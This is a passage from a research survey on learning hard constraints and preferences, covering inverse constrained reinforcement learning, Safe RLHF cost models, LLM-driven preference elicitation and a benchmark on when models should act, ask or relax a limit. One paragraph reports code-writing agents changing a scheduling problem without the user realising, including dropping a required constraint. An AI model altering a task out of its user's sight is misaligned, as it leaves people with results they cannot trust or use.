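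Different tasks provide better evidence. Suppose the porter has to take something to the square directly above X. Going through X and going round it both take two moves. If the porter goes through X even once, X must be allowed, so Y is the forbidden square. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that looks for one constraint shared by several tasks. The method sets up a game in which one player searches for a high-reward policy and the other searches for the constraint that this policy violates most relative to the expert.

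Demonstrations from people with different preferences can also help identify the constraints they share. One porter may avoid a place as a matter of taste, but if porters with very different habits all avoid it, it is more likely to be off limits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with experts who have different preferences but obey the same hard constraints. Because the data do not show which expert has which preferences, the method alternates between sorting the demonstrations into types and looking for constraints among the states that nobody visited.

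Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept that behaviour alone may not identify a single constraint, so they aim to recover the whole set of constraints that would make the expert's behaviour optimal while forbidding no more than necessary. A route that earns more reward than the expert's must include something forbidden, while one that earns less is uninformative, because the expert would have avoided it anyway. Their informal account also treats an equally rewarding route as a violation if it leaves the expert's path, although the expert may simply have had to choose between the two. Their more careful formal definition requires a constraint only where an action would have earned strictly more.

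To apply this reasoning, the system needs a model of where each action leads, which it may have to learn by exploring. Yue and colleagues prove that the error in the inferred costs depends on the errors in this model and in the system's estimate of what the expert does. Their first algorithm explores wherever doing so would most reduce the bound on the total error. Their second explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal, which avoids spending time on places no sensible route would cross. In their experiments, the second clearly outperformed other ways of exploring.

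Exploration makes the set of possible constraints more accurate, but the system needs new behaviour from the expert to choose among constraints that predict the same behaviour. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* points out that people usually supply demonstrations without regard to what the learner is unsure about, so many of them add little information. Asking the porter for a delivery to the square above X would be more informative than recording another hundred trips from S to G.

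### Learning a cost from comparisons

Someone who cannot do a task well enough to demonstrate it can still provide comparisons if they can judge the results. For example, a passenger who cannot drive can say which of two rides felt safer, and a reader can say which of two chatbot replies is more harmful without writing a better one.

The best-known use of this idea is in chatbots. Standard training from human feedback learns a single reward from people's comparisons. This causes trouble when someone asks how to make a weapon, because the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one. A person choosing the better reply overall has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the choice does not show how they did so. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead asks people separately which reply is more helpful and which is more harmless. The first set of answers trains a reward model, and the second trains a cost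 model. The chatbot then learns to maximize reward while keeping its average cost under a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

Comparisons alone cannot show which replies are acceptable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model therefore also uses a label for each reply, "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons rank the replies, and the labels set the threshold between safe and unsafe ones.

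*Safe RLHF* tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds of collecting judgements, training the two models and then retraining Alpaca. Before the second and third rounds, it also searched for prompts that provoked harmful replies. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later collected both separate judgements and single overall judgements of the same answers, so that researchers could compare the two kinds.

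A limit on the average cost does not guarantee that the trained chatbot is likely to meet it on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead requires the chatbot to meet the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only the average, and SafeDPO simplifies the training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes. All of these methods depend on a cost model that measures harm correctly.

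### The right order but the wrong average

A cost model can rank every pair of options correctly and still be wrong about whether a limit is met. Suppose a driving program makes four trips with true costs of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the average cost must not exceed 1. The true average is 2, so the program breaks the limit. A model that learned costs of 0, 0, 0 and 3 ranks the trips correctly and places each one on the correct side of 1. But its average is 0.75, so the system would accept the program.

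People would give the same answers whether the fourth trip cost 3 or 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 already predicts the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so further comparisons with the safe trips hardly change the estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this is a common problem in safety, because accidents tend to cluster. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to be in a position to hit another. Most trips therefore cost little and a few cost a great deal. Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a more symmetrical spread of costs and so underestimate the average.

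Their remedy changes how the model learns from the "unsafe" labels. They put the limit at 0 on the learned scale, so the learned costs in the example become −1, −1, −1 and 2. If Ĉ is the learned cost of an unsafe trip, the usual training loss is

−log σ(Ĉ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The loss falls as Ĉ rises above 0, but at 2 it is already small and exerts little further pressure. Li, Ruan and Geng replace it with

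−log σ(Ĉ − δ)

The number δ defines a "dead zone" just above the limit. An unsafe trip now has to score well above δ, not just above 0, before the pressure fades. With δ at 2, the pressure on the unsafe trip in the example is about four times as strong as before, and its cost has to reach 4 to give the same loss that a cost of 2 gave before. At a cost of 4, the average is 0.25, which is above the limit, so the system would reject the program.

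The paper proves that, from the same starting point, the new loss gives every unsafe trip a higher learned cost at each step of training. This makes the estimate more cautious but not necessarily correct. In the example, the true figure on the new scale is 7, which cannot be determined from the labels.

The system first learns costs from comparisons and labels collected in advance, with δ fixed. Then, while the policy is learning, people judge small batches of its new behaviour, and the system uses their judgements to refine the cost model. It also compares the share of trips that the model classes as unsafe with the share that people label unsafe, and raises δ if the model's share is too low. This corrects mistakes about how often the policy is unsafe, but not about how severe the violations are. In the four-trip example, both shares are one in four, so δ would not change even if the average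 were far too low.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each. In the first three, a robot has to move without exceeding a speed limit. In the others, it has to reach or push things without hitting obstacles. The table gives the true average cost of the final policy. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from people's judgements of whether each moment is safe. The last column uses the cost learning from *Safe RLHF*.

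| Task | Limit | True costs given | Dead zone | RLSF | Standard Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 3.26 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 3.66 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 8.20 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 20.05 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 4.26 | 50.78 |

The standard model exceeded the limit by 12 to 35 per cent on every task except Walker2d. The dead-zone method stayed within the limit on average in all six tasks, although the spread between runs on Push and Button was wide enough for some to exceed it. RLSF was safe but earned little reward. On Goal, it earned 5.78, compared with 23.41 for the dead-zone method and 23.50 for a learner that had the true costs. Caution reduced the dead-zone method's reward more on Push, where it earned a third less than that learner.

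Both stages mattered. On Goal, a cost model trained only on data collected in advance led to a true cost of 22.70, which is over the limit. The later judgements reduced it to 18.50. The researchers also add a term to spread out the model's costs, because a policy learns little from costs that are all alike. Without it, the reward on Goal fell from 23.4 to 20.7.

The size of δ also matters. A value of 0.1 changed little, 2 made the robot too cautious, and 1 worked best. Li, Ruan and Geng also tried a simpler remedy, which was to keep the standard model and set a stricter limit. This lowered the true cost too, but gave a worse balance between safety and reward. They add that it would be hard to do in practice, because the true limit can't be read from people's labels. However, δ is hard to choose for the same reason, since the comparison that favoured 1 used true costs, which are available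 in a simulator but not from people's labels.

In a smaller test with a language model, judged by another language model, the method won 82.1 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness, against 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF, and scored almost the same for helpfulness. The method assumes that people's answers contain no errors, so the results show that it can correct a bias in the cost model, but not how well it would work with careless labels.

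### Safety without separate labels

Collecting separate safety judgements takes effort, and many existing datasets contain only overall preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to infer the safety rule from such data. They assume that people who want different things often reject the same dangers. For example, one person looking for a flat may want space and another quiet, but both would refuse a flat with no fire escape.

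Lin and Brown represent each person's utility as a personal part minus a shared penalty K for anything unsafe. If K is large enough, everybody ranks every safe option above every unsafe one. For example, if behaviour lasts ten steps and personal rewards range from −1 to 1 at each step, the personal parts of two options differ by at most 20, so any K above 20 is enough. A single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the crowd will then also rank safe options first.

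The problem is that the model also learns the crowd's tastes. Suppose the options are flats A, B and C, and a fourth flat with no fire escape. If more than three quarters of the answers come from people who put space first, the model will rank A above B and B above C, whatever everyone else prefers. A system that adds this model to the reward for a new task gets both the safety rule and the majority's taste for space. The model also needs a weight, and a poorly chosen one makes the system either unsafe or useless at the new task.

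Their method therefore combines behaviours and leaves the rewards separate:

1. Sort the sets of answers into types of user, without being told who wants what.
2. For each type, learn a "skill", meaning a way of behaving that this kind of user would approve of.
3. For a new task, learn which skill to use at each moment, with only the new task's reward as a guide.

Every skill comes from people who reject danger, so combinations of skills should avoid it too. The proof requires each skill to be optimal for its type of user, and the number of violations can grow the further the skills are from optimal.

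Lin and Brown tested two versions on six simulated control tasks. They scaled the results so that a learner with the true safety signal has a reward of 1, and a learner that ignores safety has a violation score of 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus crowd reward model, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus model from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
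| Crowd skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Crowd skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed nearly all the violations and reduced the reward by less than a tenth. Separate safety comparisons still did better on both measures, so they are worth collecting where possible. The main advantage of the skills appeared when one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others. Their average reward and violations then worsened by less than 0.02, while the results of adding the crowd's reward model to the task reward worsened by at least 0.1.

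The crowd was simulated, and every user was given the same safety rule. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, the learned behaviour became less safe but still performed the tasks well. A real crowd might also disagree about what is dangerous. If a third of passengers enjoy fast driving and the rest find it frightening, they have no shared penalty for the method to infer.

### Asking for the reason as well

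A person who has just compared two clips usually knows why one was better, and a short question can record it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use such reasons, which they call justifications, to teach a simulated racing car to stay off the grass. Their system, DROPJ, learns in four steps:

1. Build a "world model", a learned simulator, from 600 recorded drives.
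2. Let a person drive in this simulator for about five minutes, and have them go onto the grass on purpose as well as driving properly.
3. Show the person 500 pairs of clips from these drives and ask for judgements.
4. Use the judgements to train a reward model, and let the car plan its actions with it.

For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. The answer sets the target probability that the Bradley–Terry model should give to the better clip. The target is 1 if only one clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe but one shows better driving.

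The model reaches a target of 0.75 when the two clips' scores differ by about 1.1, and a larger gap makes the fit worse. No finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. The reward model therefore scores leaving the road lower than driving slowly. But it still adds everything into one score, so staying off the grass remains a soft constraint. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so the model does not learn that touching the kerb is better than crossing a field.

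In ten test drives, the car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained with plain preferences (p = 0.004) or with preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.02). It also slowed down for bends and scored significantly lower on the track than the car trained with ties. Answering with justifications took 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference, so giving reasons added less than ten minutes to an hour of work. When the researchers narrowed the road, the car trained with justifications still tried to stay on it.

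Justifications also limited the damage from some mistakes. The researchers randomly changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. The car trained without justifications then drove much worse, while the one trained with DROPJ drove only slightly worse and still kept off the grass. Mistakes about unsafe clips were more serious. DROPJ partly withstood errors in up to 10 per cent of those answers, but broke down above 15 per cent.

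This is one of the few studies here in which a person gave the answers, though one labeller gave almost all of them and a second served as a check. The approach can also handle several dangers by ranking them. In a harder version of the game, the person names the worst thing in either clip, such as a collision, a pothole or grass, and the target for a collision is at least as close to 1 as the targets for the others.

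### When people break their own limits

Demonstrations are useful evidence of a limit only if the person kept to it. Suppose the porter, late for a delivery, once goes straight through X and Y. Any constraint that includes either square then gives the record a probability of zero, however many careful trips the record contains, so the system concludes that both squares are allowed. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave rules that people usually but not always obey to future work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* has the same weakness with groups of experts. It considers only states that no expert visited as candidates, so one careless expert can rule out a real constraint.

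One reply is to set the limit on violations above zero, so that the system can assume the porter sometimes passes the sleeping patients but keeps the average low. This makes the method less brittle, but it treats the porter's mistakes as permitted, and the robot may then pass the patients whenever doing so saves time. Another reply is to learn from several people who make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows how to infer rewards from a group in which nobody behaves optimally, but it does not deal with constraints. Adding more people helps only if their mistakes differ. If every driver on a road exceeds the speed limit, the system cannot learn the limit from their driving, however much of it the system observes.

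Comparisons offer a better reply, because people can recognise good behaviour that they do not practise. A driver who speeds may still say that the slower of two rides is safer. The labeller in the racing study deliberately drove onto the grass and then marked those clips as unsafe, so the system learned the rule from labelled violations. This approach assumes that people's judgements are reliable, rather than their behaviour. If people no longer notice a danger because they are used to it, neither their comparisons nor their behaviour will reflect it.

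People can also avoid things that nobody forbids. A porter may not have heard that a corridor has reopened, or may be pushing a trolley too wide for it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled people whose demonstrations are inefficient because the robot's controls limit them. Its method lets the robot look for quicker ways to reach the goal, including through places the person never went. For the porter's detour, this method would send the robot through X and Y, while inverse constrained reinforcement learning would forbid them. The recorded trips are consistent with both, so someone has to ask the porter which is right.

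## The view that people should simply say what they want

The porter could explain the detour in one sentence: "I go round because patients are asleep in those rooms." This gives both the rule and the reason for it, and the reason suggests that the robot may use the corridor when the rooms are empty. The robot might not learn as much from hundreds of recorded trips.

Someone looking for a flat can be just as brief: "I can't pay more than 1,500, and I'd give up some quiet for more space, because I work from home." The first part rules out flat D. The second suggests that w is above 0.5, which makes A the best of the remaining flats. The third mentions working from home, which was not on the list of features, and a system could then ask about room for a desk.

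Preference learners depend on a list of features, and constraint acquisition depends on a set of candidate rules, but either can be incomplete. In conversation, people can mention things the designer never thought of. Until recently, an expert had to turn such remarks into something a program could use. Language models can now do much of this translation, and they can also ask about what the person left out.

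People leave out a lot when they say what they want. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who enjoys articles about tennis. The reader may follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve. A few examples of articles they liked might not show which, but asking them one question would.

### Language models that ask the questions

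Li, Tamkin and colleagues describe the aim as keeping a weighted sum as small as possible:

α × (the person's effort) + β × (disagreement between the system's decisions and the person's)

Labelling examples is easy, but each label reveals little about what a person wants. A full written description can reveal more, but it is hard to write, and the writer has to foresee the awkward cases. An alternative, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model read the conversation so far and write the next question. The model might invent an article about fusion cooking and ask whether the person would read it, whether they like reading about health, or what they do in their free time and why. Open questions can reveal the most, but they may be too broad to answer easily.

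The researchers tested this with 388 people and GPT-4. The tasks were to predict which articles a person would read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they wanted a program to accept. The email task is close to learning a hard constraint, because an address is either valid or not and people differ about which lengths and special characters to allow. After up to five minutes of questions, the person and the model separately judged new cases. GATE often drew out more useful information than people's own written descriptions or labelled examples. Participants also found that it took less effort, and the questions raised points they had not thought of.

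GATE leaves the choice of question to the language model, which keeps no explicit record of what is still uncertain. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, therefore divide the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. The language model lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
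2. The ranking sets the prior. Every weight has an average of zero, but the weights of important features vary more, on the assumption that people differ more about them.
3. The Bayesian program considers questions that compare one pair of features with another, and picks the most informative.
4. The language model puts the question into words and writes an example article for each option.
5. The program updates its estimate of the weights from the answer, using the Bradley–Terry model.

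The program measures how informative a question is by its expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer to q)]

Here θ is the person's weights, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the three affordable flats, with every w equally likely and β at 10, "A or C?" scores about 0.66 bits, "A or B?" about 0.45 and "B or C?" about 0.33. The program would therefore ask about A and C, as minimax regret and SetMargin did. However, the score counts any reduction in uncertainty, even one that cannot affect the recommendation. After learning that w is above 0.5, the program would keep asking questions to narrow w further, although A is already the best flat.

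Handa and colleagues assigned about 40 people to each method. After five minutes of questions, each system predicted which of two New York Times articles the person would prefer, for 15 pairs. Given the same answers, the Bayesian program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Its questions also led to better predictions than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. This suggests that the language model was more useful for supplying features and wording than for tracking a person's preferences. However, open-ended questions had a large advantage over questions that restricted people to two options. OPEN also turns everything into weights, so it would treat a rent limit as a soft constraint.

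### Turning a conversation into rules

GATE rereads the whole conversation each time it makes a decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, which instead turns the conversation into a short list of written rules that the person can read and another language model can use. CLIPR is for requests that several actions would satisfy. For example, if someone asks for a drink with their sandwich, iced tea, water and coffee all meet the request, but the person may like only cold drinks.

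CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and their possible answers, without being told which answers the person prefers. A language model looks for differences between the options that the conversation has not yet covered, such as temperature or sweetness. It asks the person about them until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a question limit. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold" and applies them to new requests.

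While the rules are in use, CLIPR tracks the share of decisions the person accepts and looks for a problem when the latest batch falls well below the average. With the researchers' usual setting, if the average were 80 per cent and the standard deviation 4 points, it would look for a problem when a batch fell below 74 per cent. It may then ask the person another question and propose a new version of the rules. It adopts the new version only if that version does at least as well as the current one on decisions the person has already judged.

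The researchers tested CLIPR on choosing items in a kitchen, tidying a house and fetching objects. Another language model simulated the user, with fixed preferences. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action, averaged over four language models. CIPHER is an earlier method that learns from the user's corrections.

| Task | No information about preferences | GATE | CIPHER (better version) | CLIPR |
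|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Tidying | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

CLIPR did best on all three tasks and made up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute its lead over GATE to the written rules. But CLIPR is also given example tasks and can ask questions after its decisions go wrong, so the comparison does not show how much the rules contribute. CLIPR also relies on the person to accept or correct every decision, so fewer calls do not mean that people have less to do. In these tests, the answer key took the person's place.

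The rules often worked for language models other than the one that wrote them, sometimes better than those models' own rules, although this varied between tasks. Checking new versions also gave some protection against bad answers. When the simulated user deliberately contradicted its own preferences, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed changes, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than if it had accepted them all.

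Thirty people then used CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in a kitchen task, answering up to five questions at the start. On requests similar to the examples, CLIPR was right 84 per cent of the time, GATE 70 per cent and CIPHER 61 per cent. On less familiar requests the figures were 87, 85 and 81 per cent, and the difference between CLIPR and GATE was not statistically significant. Participants rated CLIPR as taking less effort and causing less frustration, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

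Even a readable rule can differ slightly from what the person said. In the paper's excerpt from the study, a participant asks the system to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR writes a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. If the person finished lunch at 1 pm, the system would stop offering coffee an hour too early, and they would have to read the rule closely to notice. CLIPR also assumes that preferences are stable, so its updates are meant to correct misunderstandings rather than follow changes of mind.

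### Turning a conversation into an optimisation model

Written rules are enough for choosing a drink, but a timetable needs a solver. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studies language models that turn what a person says into an optimisation model, run a solver, explain the result and revise the model in response to complaints. In its example, ten San Francisco schools must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. The city wants to spread pupils across the three times so that it needs fewer buses, and to avoid large changes from the current schedule.

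A school principal might say only that early mornings are hard for families. The most structured version of the agent has four tools for acting on such remarks. It can fix or forbid a start time for one school, change the weight on one of the city's aims, put an upper limit on one of them, or remove a constraint it added earlier. By choosing a tool, the agent also decides whether a remark expresses a preference or a hard constraint. It could turn "Keep the disruption down" into a larger weight or a limit of 16 minutes on the average change. Because the agent may choose wrongly, the tool for removing constraints is important.

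The researchers tested this with 436 users simulated by GPT-4.1. Each had a utility function based on one school's start time, the number of pupils starting at once and the average change. Half spoke vaguely and half precisely. The score in the table is the utility of the chosen schedule divided by the highest possible utility.

| What the simulated user did | Average score | Found a best schedule |
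|---|---|---|
| Accepted the default schedule | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| Sent one message | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Sent one message with everything relevant in it | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Had a conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

These results count against the simplest form of this view, in which people say what they want once and the system carries it out. Even the precise speakers who tried to include everything found a best schedule only 33.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent in conversation. Drossman and colleagues explain that people often discover what they care about only when they see a concrete proposal. For instance, a parent may ask for a later start and worry about crowded buses only after seeing the schedule.

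The size of the gain is less certain, because the simulated users had help that people lack. A tool showed them whether a schedule was the best possible for them, and half of them also learned which of their aims it missed. The researchers counted the best schedule that came up at any point in the conversation as the result. A real user might settle for a worse schedule or fail to recognise the best one.

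The study also compared four designs, all using GPT-4.1:

| Design | Average score | Found a best schedule | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| With a description of the problem and a solver that runs automatically | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| With the solver's results also in readable form | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| With the four tools instead of code | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

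The general chatbot often tried schedules one by one without using a solver. More worryingly, the agents that wrote code could change the problem without the user realising. In one conversation, an agent suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent removed the requirement that one of the schools have a start time. No real district could use the resulting schedule, but the principal could not tell this from the conversation. The four tools cannot remove that requirement, so this mistake is impossible with them.

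With GPT-5, the general chatbot found an optimal schedule 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for the agent with tools. The gap had narrowed and may be smaller still with newer models. But this problem is small enough for a chatbot to search by trial and error, which would not work for a district with hundreds of schools.

### When to act, ask or relax a limit

A system that can ask anything also needs to be able to tell when to stop. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule based on whether the missing information affects the choice. Let U again be the set of utility functions that fit what the person has said, and let Γ(u) contain the best options in the feasible set F according to u. The rule has three parts:

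- Act if at least one option belongs to Γ(u) for every u in U.
- Ask if there are feasible options but none belongs to every Γ(u).
- Propose relaxing a constraint if F is empty.

The flats give an example of each:

| What the person has said | Best flat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,500 a month, and space matters more than quiet | A, for every remaining w | Recommend A |
| At most 1,500 a month, with nothing about space or quiet | A if w is above 0.5, C if it is below | Ask "A or C?" |
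| At most 1,350 a month, space of at least 0.4 and quiet of at least 0.5 | None | Propose changing a limit |

In the first case, the system doesn't have the exact value of w, but no answer would change the recommendation. In the last case, no information about w would help, because none of the flats meets all three requirements.

Under this rule, the system acts exactly when minimax regret is 0. This is strict because it ignores how much is at stake. In the second case, minimax regret would allow the system to recommend B as a compromise, while this rule requires it to ask. That seems right for choosing a flat, but many people choosing a sandwich would rather have a reasonable guess than another question.

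Li, Lin and colleagues based a test on this rule, with 4,320 prompts about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people from two groups. Some tasks leave out part of a person's ranking, some don't specify how to combine a group's rankings, and some have constraints that may conflict. A solver computes the correct response.

The tasks come in pairs. In one pair, four residents have ranked four apartments, and they want to avoid one that anybody ranks very low. The first task leaves out how one resident ranks two of the apartments, but the same apartment is best either way, so the system should choose it without asking. The second leaves out a different comparison by the same resident, and the best apartment depends on the answer, so the system should ask. A model that asks whenever information is missing would get only the second task right.

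| Model | Correct decision | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

Astra's figure for pairs is almost exactly what one would expect if its mistakes on the two tasks were independent, so the lower figures are not evidence of a separate weakness. Most errors, 303 of Astra's 321 and 468 of Claude's 551, were on tasks where the model should have acted. Astra got 14 per cent of those tasks wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent of the tasks that required a question or a change to a constraint.

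Unnecessary questions can do harm, though asking one is usually better than choosing the wrong flat. About 130 of Astra's errors were on tasks about constraints in which an acceptable option already existed. If a system responds to such a task by proposing a higher rent limit, the person may agree to pay more than they need to.

The models worked without tools, and judging whether an option exists can be hard without a solver. In a separate test on matching two groups, Claude proposed relaxing a constraint in 5 to 10 per cent of the solvable problems when each group had four members, and in 95 to 100 per cent when each had six or eight. These results are a good reason to have a solver check feasibility and use the language model for the conversation, as Drossman and colleagues do.

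### How the instructions changed the decisions

The researchers reran 2,160 of the tasks on three of the models, with more detailed instructions. One version specified every field of the answer in JSON, a standard data format. Another also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of correct decisions, and the second is the share of answers that also passed a strict check of their content.

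| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% / 50.8% | 85.7% / 32.2% | 92.1% / 50.8% |
| Every field specified | 94.6% / 94.4% | 90.6% / 87.1% | 95.8% / 95.8% |
| Fields and evidence | 97.6% / 97.5% | 94.2% / 91.8% | 97.0% / 97.0% |

The low content scores in the first row partly reflect formatting. On the full set of tasks, Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint all 720 times, but every one of those answers failed the check because the resulting choice was missing from the field the checker read. The original instructions had not made clear that the choice belonged there, and some answers gave it in another field. The scores therefore don't show that Astra was unable to propose a usable change.

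The improvement in decisions is harder to dismiss, because the checker scored them separately from the rest of the content. The effect was larger on another set of tasks, in which the researchers made the two halves of each pair look more alike. Specifying the fields raised the share of these pairs that Astra got right from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent. This may be because having to fill in a specific question or choice makes a model work out whether it needs one. In the test with 2,160 tasks, however, specifying the fields slightly lowered Astra's accuracy on constraints, from 91.4 to 89.7 per cent. A single score for how well a model decides when to ask is therefore not very informative unless the instructions are given with it.

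### Repairing an impossible request

When no option meets every requirement, the system can tell the user which requirements conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of requirements that cannot all be met, but could be if any one were dropped. To find one, a solver can remove each requirement in turn and check whether any option meets the rest. If none does, the remaining requirements still conflict, so the solver leaves that requirement out. Otherwise, it puts the requirement back.

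No flat suits the person who wants to pay at most 1,350, with space of at least 0.4 and quiet of at least 0.5. To find the conflict, the solver leaves out one requirement at a time. Without the quiet requirement, there is still no suitable flat, because only C is cheap enough and it is too small, so the solver discards that requirement. Without the rent limit, A, B and D are large enough, so the solver keeps the limit. Without the space requirement, C is suitable, so the solver keeps that too. The conflict is therefore between rent and space. This process is slow when there are dozens of requirements. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, speeds up the search by dividing the requirements into halves, much as QuAcq does with variables.

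Finding the conflict does not settle how to repair it. Raising the rent limit to 1,400 would make room for A, which is large enough but fails the quiet requirement that the solver discarded. A repair has to satisfy all the requirements that remain, so the solver has to bring that one back and work out what each flat would need:

| Flat | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| A | Pay 50 more and lower the minimum for quiet by 0.3 |
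| B | Pay 100 more |
| C | Lower the minimum for space by 0.2 |
| D | Pay 550 more |

Li, Lin and colleagues define the best repair as the permitted change with the lowest cost that makes at least one option feasible. This cost is hard to measure. If it is the number of requirements changed, B, C and D tie at one. D is clearly a worse repair than B because it breaks the same limit by more, but choosing between B and C means comparing money with space. The benchmark avoids such comparisons. In one of its apartment tasks, the system can raise either the rent limit from 7,000 to 10,000 or the commute limit from 18 to 52 minutes, and the checker accepts either change.

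A practical system can offer the person both B and C. The agent with tools in the school study did something similar when a principal wanted a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere. It reported that the average change would be at least 16 minutes with that start time, and offered to allow a larger change, try 8:40 for that school, or protect a smaller group of schools from disruption. The person's choice shows the system which of the stated limits can move.

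The system should never offer to relax certain limits. A hospital can ask a nurse to give up a preferred day off, but it cannot shorten the legally required rest period. Somebody therefore has to mark which requirements are negotiable before the solver looks for the least disruptive repair.

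## Is a hard constraint more than a large penalty?

Some researchers think a negotiable limit, such as a tenant's budget, differs only in degree from a fixed one, such as a nurse's legal rest period. In their view, breaking any rule carries a penalty, and a hard constraint is a rule with a very large penalty. Others think a system should keep constraints separate from whatever it maximises. A single score is simpler to learn and optimise, but a system that uses one can break any rule if the gain is large enough.

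### Can one reward express every goal?

The first view goes back to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. According to this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. The preferences are between gambles, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and they must satisfy five axioms:

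- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles stays the same if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.
- Continuity: if A is better than C and C is better than D, some mixture of A and D is exactly as good as C.
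- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two sequences of events multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee that a utility function exists. With the fifth, the utility also splits into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

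An absolute limit violates continuity. Suppose the person looking for a flat, with w at 0.7, prefers A to C and C to D, but refuses any chance of ending up with D, which they cannot afford. Continuity requires some gamble between A and D to be exactly as good as C. No such gamble exists, because one with no chance of D is just A, which is better than C, and one with any chance of D is unacceptable.

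A limit on the average breaks independence as well. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of D. The person then prefers C to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of D, because the gamble is over the limit. Mixing C half and half with A gives an even chance of A or C, worth 0.55. Mixing the gamble with A in the same way reduces the chance of D to 10 per cent, which is within the limit, and the result is worth about 0.72. The person now prefers the mixture containing the gamble, which reverses the original preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can break both axioms.

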